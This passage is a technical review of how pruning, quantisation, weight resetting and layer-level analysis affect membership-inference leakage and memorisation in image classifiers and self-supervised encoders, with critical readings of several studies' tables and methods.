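Huang and colleagues also tried to reconstruct input images from the activations of pruned networks and of networks with added noise. At equal accuracy, the pruned networks revealed less. But the attacker had to reverse the pruned network's activations using only the unpruned network's weights, which made the attack harder. None of the experiments tested whether an image had been in the training set. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) examine the related claim that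 sending fewer activations reveals less about the input. They separate the values the sender keeps from the positions of those values, which can also carry information, as a pruning mask can.

### Keeping every weight at lower precision

Quantisation also shrinks a network, but it keeps every weight and stores each one less precisely. With b bits, a weight can take 2^b values, usually evenly spaced between the smallest and largest weights. If the weights run from −1 to 1, 8 bits give steps of about 0.008 and 4 bits give steps of about 0.13, so a weight of 0.537 becomes 0.6 at 4 bits. Going from the usual 32 bits to 4 saves as much space as deleting seven out of every eight weights, ignoring the space needed to store the positions of the remaining weights.

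Fu, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, ran eight membership attacks on networks compressed with six quantisation methods. Three of the methods quantise a network after training, and the other three also train it at low precision. For each kind, the table gives the range of accuracy across the three methods for RMIA, an attack related to LiRA that needs less compute.

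| Data and network | Full precision | 4 bits, quantised after training | 4 bits, trained at low precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 87.1% | 81.4–82.6% | 70.2–87.0% |
| Texas hospital records, five-layer network | 71.9% | 70.6–71.9% | 71.1–71.8% |
| Location, five-layer network | 74.3% | 71.3–74.4% | 66.8–73.4% |
| CINIC-10, MobileNetV2 | 77.8% | 53.4–59.2% | 57.6–65.8% |

In most cases, 4-bit networks leaked nearly as much as the originals, and 8-bit quantisation of the ResNet-18 had almost no effect on leakage. On CIFAR-100, the methods that quantise after training lowered leakage by about five points, while two of the three methods that train at low precision kept it within about a point of the original. This difference fits the view that retraining restores leakage, but the third low-precision training method lowered it by 17 points, and there was no such difference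 in the Texas results.

Fu and colleagues found that MobileNetV2 was the exception, as 4-bit quantisation made its predictions on members and non-members much more alike, while the ResNet-18's predictions stayed well separated. At 2 bits, attacks on the ResNet-18 were close to guessing for most quantisation methods, but the network was often useless, and two methods left it with a training accuracy of about 1%.

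Duddu and colleagues tested the extreme case of one bit per weight and per activation. They then tried to recover the lost accuracy with distillation, which trains the binary network to match the predictions of a full-precision one. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Version | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | full precision | 99.6% | 89.0% | 58.7% |
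| | binary | 79.7% | 74.6% | 52.7% |
| | binary, distilled | 89.5% | 81.6% | 55.0% |
| Network in Network | full precision | 98.2% | 86.2% | 56.7% |
| | binary | 81.9% | 78.7% | 51.8% |
| | binary, distilled | 90.5% | 83.5% | 53.9% |

The attack's accuracy closely follows the gap between training and test accuracy. A tester who answers "member" whenever the network classifies an image correctly would have an accuracy of 50% plus half that gap. For the three versions of VGG-13 this gives 55.3%, 52.5% and 53.9%, not far below the actual attack's accuracy. The binary networks therefore leaked less mainly because they fitted their training images worse. Distillation restored the fit and some of the leakage, much as retraining did for pruned networks.

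*Bits for Privacy* (2025) reports more favourable results for quantisation. It covers only post-training quantisation, at 4, 2 and 1.58 bits, where vulnerability was up to ten times lower than at full precision, though accuracy also fell. Keeping only the last layer at higher precision gave finer control over the trade-off between accuracy and privacy. That fits the AlexNet experiments, where the last layer alone revealed about as much as all the layers together.

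Quantising a network saves the auditor storage but doesn't reduce the number of Hessian entries, because the number of weights stays the same. Yuan and Zhang assumed that the original network stays secret, but developers sometimes offer several versions of a model to suit different devices, which gives a tester more to compare. In *CompLeak*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that existing attacks did almost equally well on 8-bit and full-precision networks, and developed attacks that combine the predictions of the original and compressed versions.

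## Scoring and resetting individual weights

In the pruning experiments, researchers deleted weights that mattered little for accuracy. Others have scored weights by how much they affect the difference between members and non-members of the training set, then changed the highest-scoring ones. Fang and Kim (2026) conclude in *Learnability and Privacy Vulnerability are Entangled in a Few Critical Weights* that privacy vulnerability lies in a very small fraction of a network's weights, and that most of these weights are also critical for accuracy.

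### How the score works

The scoring needs a trained network, some of its training images (members), some images from outside the training set (non-members), and an untrained network of the same design. Fang and Kim fine-tune the trained network for 30 steps, with batches of 256 images, to keep it fitting the members while moving its outputs on the non-members towards those of the untrained network. A weight's score is the sum, over the 30 steps, of its gradient multiplied by its value.

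Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on a member and 0.90 on a non-member. The fine-tuning keeps the member probability near 0.99 and lowers the non-member probability towards 0.10, which is about what an untrained network gives each class. The network therefore drifts towards recognising only its training images. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 at every step scores 0.3, while a weight of 0.01 with the same gradient scores 0.006.

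This is the first-order pruning score applied to both goals at once. A high score therefore does not show whether the network needs the weight to classify its training images or whether the weight affects the answers on other images.

The score also provides little information about individual records. Thirty batches contain at most 7,680 images, while each CIFAR-10 network in the experiments trained on 18,000. More than half of the members are therefore not used to compute the score, and even an included image would barely change the score of a weight that matters only for that image.

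### Overlap with the weights that matter for accuracy

Fang and Kim compared their score with a measure of each weight's importance for accuracy. The correlation was 0.83 over all the weights of a ResNet-18, 0.94 in its convolutional layers and 0.68 in its normalisation layers. It was 0.77 over all the weights of a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

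Pruning keeps the weights that matter most for accuracy, and these include most of the weights with high vulnerability scores. This overlap could explain why pruned networks still leak, as Yuan and Zhang found. In the NC State press release *New Approach Finds Privacy Vulnerability and Performance Are Intertwined*, Fang says it makes reducing the vulnerability without hurting performance "extremely difficult".

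Part of the overlap arises because the score is based partly on an objective of continuing to fit the members, which ordinary training shares. Weights that matter for ordinary training therefore tend to score highly. If the accuracy measure also multiplies the gradient by the weight, as the first-order pruning score does, the two measures share a factor. Even if the weights and the two sets of gradients were all unrelated to one another and varied equally on a logarithmic scale, the logarithms of the two scores would have a correlation of 0.5.

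If the overlap is real, an auditor who keeps the weights with the highest pruning scores also keeps most of the vulnerable weights. That would ease the earlier worry that pruning scores rank record-specific weights low, but the worry would remain because Fang and Kim's score ranks those weights low too.

By contrast, *FISGuard* (2026), a paper on federated learning (where several parties train a model together without pooling their data), describes another defence that identifies parameters with little effect on classification but strong membership signals. Some vulnerable weights may therefore matter little for accuracy, and how many a researcher finds may depend on the score used.

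### Deleting, resetting and retraining

Fang and Kim tried three treatments of the top-scored weights. Each ended with fine-tuning under RelaxLoss, a defence that stops the training loss from falling too low. When they deleted the weights and trained the rest, accuracy collapsed and did not recover. In the other two treatments, they reset the weights to their values from the start of training, then trained either only the reset weights or only the others. Their final method uses the last of these, freezing the reset weights and training the others. One sentence in the paper reverses this, but the algorithm and the comparison match the description here.

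The table shows the average loss on training and test images for the two treatments that reset weights.

| Share of weights reset | Only reset weights trained: training loss | Test loss | Gap | Only other weights trained: training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.23 | 1.38 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 0.86 | 1.27 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 3% | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
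| 5% | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.35 |

A network trained with RelaxLoss from scratch had a training loss of 0.81 and a test loss of 1.54, a gap of 0.73. With 3% or 5% of the weights reset, training only the reset weights and training only the others fit the training images about equally well, but training the others gives a lower test loss and a smaller gap. The gap in the top left of the table is small because a network with only 0.1% of its weights free to train fits both training and test images badly.

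Resetting weights seems to reduce the gap more than fine-tuning alone. When 0.1% of the weights are reset and the rest are trained with RelaxLoss, which is close to fine-tuning alone, the gap is 0.62. When 5% are reset, it is 0.35. But every treatment used the same top-scored weights, so the comparison can't show whether the choice of weights matters. Resetting and freezing a random 5% would test that.

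Fang and Kim conclude that a weight's position matters more than its value, since deleting a weight removes its position and resetting it does not. As further support, they deleted 85% of the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, reset the rest to their initial values and retrained them. The retrained network was almost as accurate as the full one. This experiment repeats the lottery ticket design but omits Frankle and Carbin's control, which gave the surviving weights new random values. Without that control, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a weight's position from that of its initial value.

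Normalisation layers may also help explain why deletion did so much more damage than resetting. Each channel has a scaling weight, which usually starts training at 1. Resetting this weight lets the channel's signal through, while deleting it switches the channel off. A ResNet-18 has fewer than 10,000 weights in its normalisation layers, which is less than 0.1% of its roughly 11 million. If the scaling weights score highly, deleting 0.1% of the network could disable most of its channels.

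### Results against LiRA and RMIA

Fang and Kim combined the reset with several existing defences. Besides RelaxLoss, they used HAMP, which discourages overconfident predictions, and CCL, which changes the loss function so that losses on training images vary more. For each defence, they compared a network trained from scratch with the defence against a normally trained network that they reset and then fine-tuned with the defence. They attacked the networks with LiRA and RMIA, using eight reference models. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, with the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

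| Defence | Test accuracy | AUC, LiRA | AUC, RMIA | Members found, LiRA | Members found, RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 2.18% | 5.88% |
| RelaxLoss | 77.1% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1.38% | 0.52% |
| RelaxLoss and reset | 76.9% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.03% | 1.22% |
| HAMP | 77.8% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3.33% | 7.28% |
| HAMP and reset | 81.4% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.53% | 4.30% |
| CCL | 79.6% | 0.84 | 0.76 | 1.50% | 4.23% |
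| CCL and reset | 77.8% | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.22% | 2.80% |

The reset cut the share of members found by LiRA by more than 80% with every defence. It helped much less against RMIA. With RelaxLoss, RMIA's AUC and the share of members it found both rose slightly, although the differences are within the variation between runs. With HAMP, the AUC did not change, and RMIA was still more successful on the reset network than on one with no defence.

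Fang and Kim attribute the RelaxLoss result to instability. The accuracy of networks trained with RelaxLoss alone varied a lot between runs, which makes it harder for reference models to imitate the target, so RMIA may have underestimated the leakage before the reset. This does not explain the HAMP result, because HAMP's accuracy was stable. An auditor who ran only LiRA would have concluded that the reset removed almost all identifiable members, when RMIA showed only a modest improvement.

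The ViT results were more consistent. With RelaxLoss, the reset lowered LiRA's AUC from 0.73 to 0.56 and RMIA's from 0.73 to 0.63, with almost no change in accuracy. Fang and Kim also tried DP-SGD, which limits the influence of each record's gradient and adds random noise. With DP-SGD, the reset barely changed the AUCs but raised test accuracy from 57.6% to 60.5%. The ViTs were far less accurate than the ResNet-18, classifying only 56.5% of test images correctly even without a defence.

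On CINIC-10, a larger dataset in the style of CIFAR-10, CCL did not protect well against RMIA, and adding the reset weakened the protection further. CCL showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where HAMP alone failed to train a working network. Fang and Kim conclude that the reset improves a defence only where the defence already works. They repeated the CIFAR-100 test with 128 reference models and LiRA. This stronger attack found more members in every network, but the networks with the reset still leaked less than those without it.

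Two choices in the set-up favour the reset. Fang and Kim tuned the share of weights they reset, between 1% and 10%, for each experiment, but ran the other defences with the settings from those defences' original papers. They also report the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.001%. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so that rate allows less than one false positive, and the figures depend on the highest-scoring non-member.

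### Penalising sensitive weights

An earlier method, from Zhang, Hu and Wei's *Defending Membership Inference Attacks via Privacy-aware Sparsity Tuning* (2024), keeps every weight in training and pushes the vulnerable ones towards zero. The paper defines the loss gap as the difference between the average loss on members and on non-members. A weight's privacy sensitivity is the size of the loss gap's gradient with respect to that weight, or how fast the gap changes as the weight changes.

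In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the most sensitive 20% of the weights accounted for 89% of the total sensitivity. The concentration also appeared within each layer, so it doesn't come only from differences between layers. It is weaker than Fang and Kim's "very small fraction" suggests, and it would not help an auditor much, because the exact Hessian for a fifth of the weights would still take up about 20 terabytes.

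The PAST defence fine-tunes a trained network with a penalty on the size of each weight, and makes the penalty larger for more sensitive weights. It calculates each weight's penalty multiplier by dividing the weight's sensitivity by the layer's average and raising the result to a chosen power. For example, if a layer has four weights with sensitivities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, dividing by the average of 0.25 gives 2.8 for the first weight and 0.4 for the others. With a power of 1.3, the multipliers are about 3.8 and 0.3, so the penalty on the sensitive weight is more than twelve times as heavy. With a power of zero, all the weights face the same penalty.

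Zhang and colleagues found that the targeted penalty gave a better trade-off between accuracy and resistance to RMIA than the uniform one. This comparison is closer to the control that Fang and Kim's experiment lacks, because it keeps the type of treatment fixed and changes only which weights receive most of it. On the ResNet-18, PAST lowered the AUC of a loss-based attack from 0.72 to 0.54, while test accuracy fell from 68.4% to 67.4%.

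PAST gives weaker protection to the most vulnerable members. Zhang and colleagues picked the 500 members that were easiest to detect in the undefended network, and PAST still left 34% of them detectable at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 50% for RelaxLoss. They also ran white-box tests that reduce a record's gradient to a single number. The table gives the AUC on the ResNet-18.

| Test | No defence | PAST |
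|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Size of the gradient (sum of absolute values) | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Skewness of the gradient | 0.70 | 0.68 |

After PAST, a membership test that uses only the loss does little better than guessing, but one that uses the mean of the gradient still has an AUC of 0.80. Defending the output therefore left a lot of membership information available to white-box tests. Fang and Kim's results don't rule out this kind of leakage, because LiRA and RMIA use only outputs. But the white-box figures need replication. Without a defence, gradient size had a perfect AUC, which is odd because it usually rises and falls with the loss, and the loss had an AUC of only 0.72.

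### Sensitivity without storage

A weight can have a large effect on the loss gap without storing any information about the training data. Suppose a network for two classes ends by multiplying its raw scores by a single weight s. Its loss on an image is log(1 + e^(−sm)), where m is the correct class's lead before the multiplication. If a member has a lead of 4 and a misclassified non-member has a lead of −1, their losses are 0.02 and 1.31 when s is 1, a gap of about 1.3. Halving s changes the losses to 0.13 and 0.97 and shrinks the gap to about 0.85.

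Halving s shrinks the loss gap by a third, so s is a highly sensitive weight. But the images keep the same order by loss, so the AUC of a loss-based test does not change. The membership information is in the leads, which come from earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues justify using the loss gap partly with Sablayrolles and colleagues' theorem that a membership test needs only the loss. The theorem does not support using the gap here, because the gap is an average that can change even when the ranking of records by loss stays the same.

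The layers that Zhang and colleagues found most sensitive fit this explanation. Average sensitivity was higher in deeper layers than in early ones, and higher in normalisation and fully connected layers than in convolutional ones. Normalisation weights rescale whole channels, and the final fully connected layer produces the output, so weights in both strongly affect the loss regardless of what they store.

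Skewed scores are also common when no subset of weights is special. If the sensitivities were the absolute values of random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, the top 20% would account for 44% of the total. Zhang and colleagues measured 89%, far above that, so the concentration is real, but the scores measure each weight's influence on the loss gap.

Neither study ran a membership test that uses only the top-scored weights, so neither tested whether those weights are a sufficient subset. Such a test is feasible because the exact Hessian for 1% of a ResNet-18's weights is a manageable size. An auditor could run the Inverse Hessian Attack on the top-scored 1% and on a random 1%, and compare both with LiRA on the whole network. The auditor would have to compute the scores without the records under test, so that the choice of weights did not itself reveal membership.

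The reset experiments bear more on necessity, and their evidence is mixed. Accuracy returned while the top-scored weights stayed frozen at their initial values, so the other weights could take over what the reset weights had contributed. They could take over memorisation in the same way, since fine-tuning shows them the members again. LiRA's AUC on the ResNet-18 was still between 0.65 and 0.78 after the reset. As with the networks that Duddu and colleagues retrained, the other weights may have held this membership information all along or gained it during fine-tuning. Running the attacks between the reset and the fine-tuning would help to distinguish these possibilities, although the network may be too damaged at that point for an output-based test to work.

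Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of movement when they plotted the sensitivity of each weight in the final layer of the ResNet-18 at three points during PAST tuning. Sensitivity shifted from the heavily penalised weights to others. Tuning also lowered the layer's average sensitivity to 0.0088, compared with 0.0223 after standard training. PAST recomputes the sensitivities as training continues, so the penalty can follow the shift. An auditor could not rely on a fixed list of vulnerable weights if the developer trained the model further.

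### From single weights to whole layers

Fang and Kim (2026) reported in *Decoupling Generalizability and Membership Privacy Risks in Neural Networks* that privacy risk and the ability to classify new images occur in different layers, and that training can separate them. This sounds like the opposite of what they reported about six weeks later in their paper on individual weights.

They trained one network on a whole data set and another of the same design on half of it, so only the first was trained on the other half. They then fed images from both halves to the two networks and measured the distance between their activations in each layer. If training on an image leaves no trace in a layer, the distances should have the same distribution for both halves. In a ResNet-152 trained on TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, the distributions matched in the first three of the network's four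 stages and differed only in the last, which has three blocks of layers.

The location varied with the network's architecture. It was always the last stage in the ResNets, but the third of four stages in a transformer-like network called ATM, and it came earlier in a VGG-19 than in the shallower VGG-11. Randomly altering the training images reduced the difference but did not change where it occurred. Widening the last stage of a ResNet-18 from 256 to 2,048 channels increased the difference while adding less than three points of test accuracy. Fang and Kim also trained a simple classifier on each stage's activations. The classifiers' accuracy on new images rose quickly through the early stages and levelled off at about the point where the risk began. They infer that late layers have few general features left to learn, so they pick up features that help only on the training images.

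Three late blocks can contain a large share of a network's weights because late layers are wide. The last stage holds about a quarter of the weights of a ResNet-152 and about three quarters of those of a ResNet-18, so confining an audit to it would still leave most of the smaller network to check. The distance measure could also miss traces in early layers. Separately trained networks can order their channels differently, and the large distances this creates could hide a small difference between the two groups of images.

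Fang and Kim exploit the separation by freezing the early layers, resetting the risky ones and retraining those with a defence. Resetting several late layers reduced the leakage. Resetting only the final classification layer did not, which agrees with Feldman and Zhang's finding that little memorisation happens there. On TinyImageNet, a ResNet-18 retrained this way with RelaxLoss reached 49.6% test accuracy, compared with 46.2% when trained from scratch with RelaxLoss, and its privacy was comparable or better.

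The undefended network reached 54.6%, five points more than the network with only its risky layers protected. If those layers had held only memorisation, retraining them should have caused almost no loss. The five-point loss fits the overlap that Fang and Kim later measured between individual weights better than it fits a clean division between layers.

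## Removing neurons and layers from image classifiers

Experiments that reset layers and switched off neurons contradict much of an older view of image classifiers, in which early layers learn general features and later layers memorise. The main evidence for that view is two studies from 2021, which came before these experiments. Fang and Kim's finding that privacy risk arises in a network's late layers fits the older view.

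### The case for late layers

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured the layer at which a network settles on an answer for an image. After each layer, they found the 30 training images whose activations were most similar to the image's and took their most common label. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this label always matches the network's final answer.

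Typical images had small prediction depths, while mislabelled or confusing ones often settled only in the last layers. Baldock and colleagues randomised 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and tracked the votes layer by layer through a VGG-16. In the early layers, the votes tended to place mislabelled images in their true classes, and they switched to the wrong labels only later. Answers that settled late also depended more on which images were in the training set. Networks trained on different random 90% samples of the data, 250 in all, agreed less often about images with large prediction depths.

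In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the classes in each layer's activations. They shuffled some labels in CIFAR-100 and trained a VGG-16 until it had memorised them. In the early layers, the mislabelled images were still grouped with their true classes, and grouping by wrong label appeared abruptly in the last few layers. The early layers had received sizeable gradients throughout training, so a lack of training doesn't explain the difference.

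They then returned only the last convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training. The network recovered more than 90% of the best test accuracy it had reached before it memorised the wrong labels. Changing the weights gives stronger evidence than watching activations, but it shows only that the damage to test accuracy depended on that layer. Earlier layers could have stored information about the wrong labels that had no effect without the last convolutional layer's final weights.

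The votes have a similar weakness. Suppose a network has memorised the label "lorry" for a photograph of a cat. The vote returns "lorry" only once the photograph's activations are close to those of many lorries. An early layer might already have given the photograph an unusual activation that later layers turn into "lorry", but its 30 nearest neighbours would still be cats. Prediction depth therefore measures where a memorised label shows up in the vote, which may be well after the layer that stores it.

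Becker and colleagues' recent work on random labels supports this distinction. They added an output layer for predicting arbitrary labels after each of the 12 blocks of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was near zero after the first block and rose with depth to about 70% after the last. By the data-processing inequality, later activations cannot contain more information about an image than earlier ones, so the later blocks only make that information easier for a single layer to extract.

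Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever the output layer after the last block predicted its arbitrary labels correctly. Accuracy on those labels fell sharply after the last block but rose after blocks 2 to 6. The memorisation had moved to earlier layers, where the penalty did not apply. An auditor who tested only the last block of such a network would underestimate how much it had memorised.

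### Resetting one layer at a time

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) challenged the late-layer view. They trained a ResNet-9, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers) after mislabelling 10% of the training images.

They calculated each layer's gradient separately for the correctly labelled and the mislabelled images. The mislabelled images, a tenth of the total, contributed about as much as the rest, so each one contributed roughly ten times as much as a correctly labelled image. No layer, including the last, received much more from the mislabelled images than from the others. The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below −0.75 for most of the period when the ResNet-9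 was learning the wrong labels.

Maini and colleagues concluded that mislabelled images influence every layer, but this is weak evidence about where the network stores the wrong labels. The gradients from the correctly labelled and mislabelled images add up to the total gradient, which training pushes towards zero. If the correctly labelled images contribute 1.0 to the gradient of a weight and the total is 0.1, the mislabelled ones must contribute −0.9. Towards the end of training, the two groups' gradients will be similar in size and opposite in direction in every layer, regardless of where the wrong labels are stored.

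Layer rewinding tests more directly where a network stores memorised labels. Maini and colleagues took a trained network, returned one layer to its weights from earlier in training, and measured how often the network still gave mislabelled images their wrong labels. The network had learned fewer than 20% of these labels by the 30th of 50 passes over the data. If the last layers had stored the wrong labels, rewinding those layers to before the 30th pass should have erased most of them, but it had little effect.

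Which layers mattered most depended on the network and the data. In the ResNet-50, the third group of layers mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. This may explain why the results conflict with those of Stephenson and colleagues, who used a different network, 100 classes and up to 1,000 passes over the data. Rewinding couldn't isolate memorisation, because the layers that mattered for mislabelled images also mattered for correctly labelled ones.

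Maini and colleagues therefore added a retraining step. They reset one layer of a trained ResNet-9 to its initial weights, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again predicted the wrong training labels for nearly 100% of the mislabelled images, although the reset layer had been retrained without them.

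When this happens, the frozen layers must contain the information that links each image to its wrong label. For example, an earlier layer may produce activations for the cat photograph that resemble those for a lorry. A later layer that learns about lorries from ordinary pictures will then classify the photograph as a lorry. The reset layer was therefore not needed for memorisation, though it may have held a second copy of this information before the reset.

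If the wrong labels do not come back, the experiment does not show where they were stored. Many settings of the reset layer classify the correctly labelled images equally well, but only some of them bring back the wrong labels, and training can end at either kind. In the MNIST network, retraining layer 5 passed through a setting at which over 70% of the mislabelled images got their wrong labels back, then ended at one where fewer than 10% did. The frozen layers did not change, so they must have held the information for most of those images throughout. Maini and colleagues explain this clearly, although their appendix still describes layers 4 and 5 as important for memorising mislabelled images.

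Maini and colleagues repeated the experiment on correctly labelled but atypical images, which networks usually get wrong unless they have trained on them. Whichever layer was reset, the network classified the atypical images with 100% accuracy after retraining on typical images alone. Maini and colleagues concluded that memorisation of atypical images is even more spread out. But their cut-off included images that networks get right up to half the time without training on them, so the reset layer could have relearned some of them from general features.

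Resetting one layer also can't show whether a network would keep its memorised labels if several were reset at once. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested this on text, using four 12-layer language models fine-tuned on 12 classification tasks with 15% of the labels wrong. They retrained layers and also replaced them with layers from a model fine-tuned on the correct labels. For most combinations of model and task, changing any single layer undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two tasks they examined most closely, they had to change between 7 and 10 layers to undo all of it.

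They also checked their methods by forcing a model to memorise wrong labels in two chosen layers. Retraining and swapping almost always identified those layers. A gradient method and a probe trained to recognise mislabelled examples from the activations each had a top choice that was right only a little over 60% of the time. These two methods differ in detail from Maini's and Baldock's, but the result is a reason to give more weight to experiments that reset layers than to gradients or activations. The important layers again varied by task, and deeper layers mattered more in tasks where the model did better on new data.

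### How many neurons it takes to flip a prediction

Maini and colleagues then searched at the level of individual neurons, counting each channel of a convolutional layer as one neuron. For a given training image, their search uses gradients to find the neuron whose removal would most raise the loss on that image while keeping the average loss on a random batch of other images low. It sets that neuron's output to zero and repeats until the network's prediction for the image changes. They averaged the network's predictions over five noisy copies of the image so that the search would not exploit small quirks of a single input.

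The search covered 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images in a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. Flipping the prediction required removing 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. More than 90% of the mislabelled images required fewer than ten. Removing a mislabelled image's neurons left accuracy on the rest of the training set about 10% higher on average than removing a correctly labelled image's neurons. The neurons were scattered over many layers, in much the same pattern for both groups.

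The results suggest that a few neurons store each wrong label, but fragile predictions could also produce them. If every removal cut the top answer's lead over the runner-up by 0.4, a prediction with a lead of 2 would flip after five removals and one with a lead of 6 after 15, even if the same number of neurons contributed to both. Baldock and colleagues found that images whose predictions settle only in later layers, as those of mislabelled images often do, tend to have smaller leads. Flipping a fragile prediction would also do less damage to other images, because it takes fewer removals. Comparing mislabelled images with correctly labelled ones that have the same lead would separate the two explanations.

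The number of neurons also distinguishes the mislabelled images from the other group fairly well, with an AUC of 0.89. An existing method based on how early a network learns an image had an AUC of 0.87, and one based on how quickly it forgets an image had an AUC of 0.93. All these images were in the training set, so the AUC does not show whether the count would separate members from non-members.

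In the same study, Maini and colleagues used a ResNet-9 trained with only 40% of its weights as a baseline for example-tied dropout, a training method that confines memorisation to chosen neurons. The sparse network still learned 99.8% of the wrong labels and classified all the correctly labelled training images correctly. This shows that a sparse network has enough capacity to memorise, but not that 40% of the weights of an ordinary trained network would contain all its memorised labels.

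### A few neurons per image, or a few for the whole training set

In their abstract, Maini and colleagues describe memorisation as often confined to "around 5" neurons or channels of the model. This figure comes from an average of 5.1 over separate searches, each of which found the neurons for one image. It does not mean that one group of five neurons holds everything the network has memorised. The number of neurons that matter for all the memorised images together depends on how much the groups overlap.

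Suppose a network has 2,000 channels and each memorised image depends on five of them. If every image depends on the same five, those five account for all the memorisation. If each image's five are chosen at random, 100 images together involve about 22% of the channels and 1,000 images about 92%. The average is five channels per image in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. The observed neurons are scattered over many layers, much as they are for correctly labelled images, which gives no sign of a single specialised group.

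An auditor interested in one record could save a lot of computation by analysing only a small group of neurons. Five channels with 3-by-3 filters over 256 input channels have 11,520 incoming weights, and the Hessian for these weights has about 133 million entries, about a quarter as many as the Hessian for Suri and colleagues' Purchase-100 network. But the auditor would first have to find the neurons, and the search needs gradients for the whole network at every step. The search would also return a group of neurons for a non-member, because every prediction depends on some neurons.

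The difference between one record and many also matters for machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training records from a finished model. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, study methods that do this by changing only some of the model's parameters. If different records depend on different neurons, removing 1,000 records could require changes to most of the network.

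*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few channels in a network matter for a whole group of images. The network was a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water. It learned to rely on the background, so it did badly on the exceptions.

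| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Water birds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Land birds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Water birds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |

For each group, You and colleagues zeroed the one, two or three channels with the largest gradients on that group's images. Training accuracy changed by up to 12.0 percentage points in the two minority groups and by at most 2.2 points in the other two. Accuracy on new images from the minority groups stayed relatively stable, which supports the idea that the channels helped the network memorise its training images.

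The comparison between groups is less convincing, because the minority groups probably have many more images near the boundary between the two answers. Almost any change to the network would then move their accuracy more than that of groups at 97%. The network also misclassified more than half of its training images of land birds on water, so it had not memorised most of that group. Setting random channels to zero would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen channels.

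### Encoders trained without labels

Wrong labels and flipped predictions don't help measure memorisation in networks that train without labels. Self-supervised learning trains an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, on unlabelled images. Many methods train it to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image, such as different crops. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) developed measures of memorisation for these encoders in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*.

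LayerMem scores a layer by comparing an encoder that trained on an image with one that did not. For each encoder, it measures the distance between the layer's outputs for two altered versions of the image. The score is the second encoder's distance minus the first's, divided by their sum. If the distance is 0.4 in the encoder that trained on the image and 0.6 in the other, the score is 0.2.

In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the average score for 100 random training images rose from 0.09 after the first layer to 0.31 after the eighth. Each layer added about 0.03, so the late layers had high scores mainly because the score accumulates. For the 50 most memorised images, the average rose from 0.14 to 0.82, also in fairly even steps. In a small vision transformer, the fully connected layers added more to the score than the attention layers did, with 0.022 compared with 0.010 in the last block.

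Different layers also memorised different images. The lists of the 100 most memorised images for layers 7 and 8 had 94 in common, while those for layers 1 and 8 had only 16. An auditor who used only the last layer to identify the most exposed records would miss most of the images on the first layer's list.

For single neurons and channels, Wang and colleagues defined UnitMem. It takes a unit's average activation over altered versions of each training image, finds the image with the highest value, and calculates

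(highest − mean of the others) / (highest + mean of the others).

If one image activates a unit at 9 and the others average 1, the score is 0.8. Wang and colleagues found units with high scores in every layer, including the first, although the average was higher in deeper layers. The images that most strongly activated the highest-scoring units also tended to be those the whole encoder had memorised most.

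UnitMem has no comparison with an encoder that never trained on the image, so it may partly measure how selective a unit is. A unit with an activation of 9 for each of 50 images and 0 for the other 4,950 would score 0.98, although it responds equally to all 50. To check that the score can detect memorisation, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned single units on one image and confirmed that their scores rose. Training with differential privacy lowered the average score, but some units still scored high at the strictest setting they used, an epsilon of 8. Those high scores are hard to interpret, because this guarantee still lets one record change the probability of an outcome by a factor of nearly 3,000.

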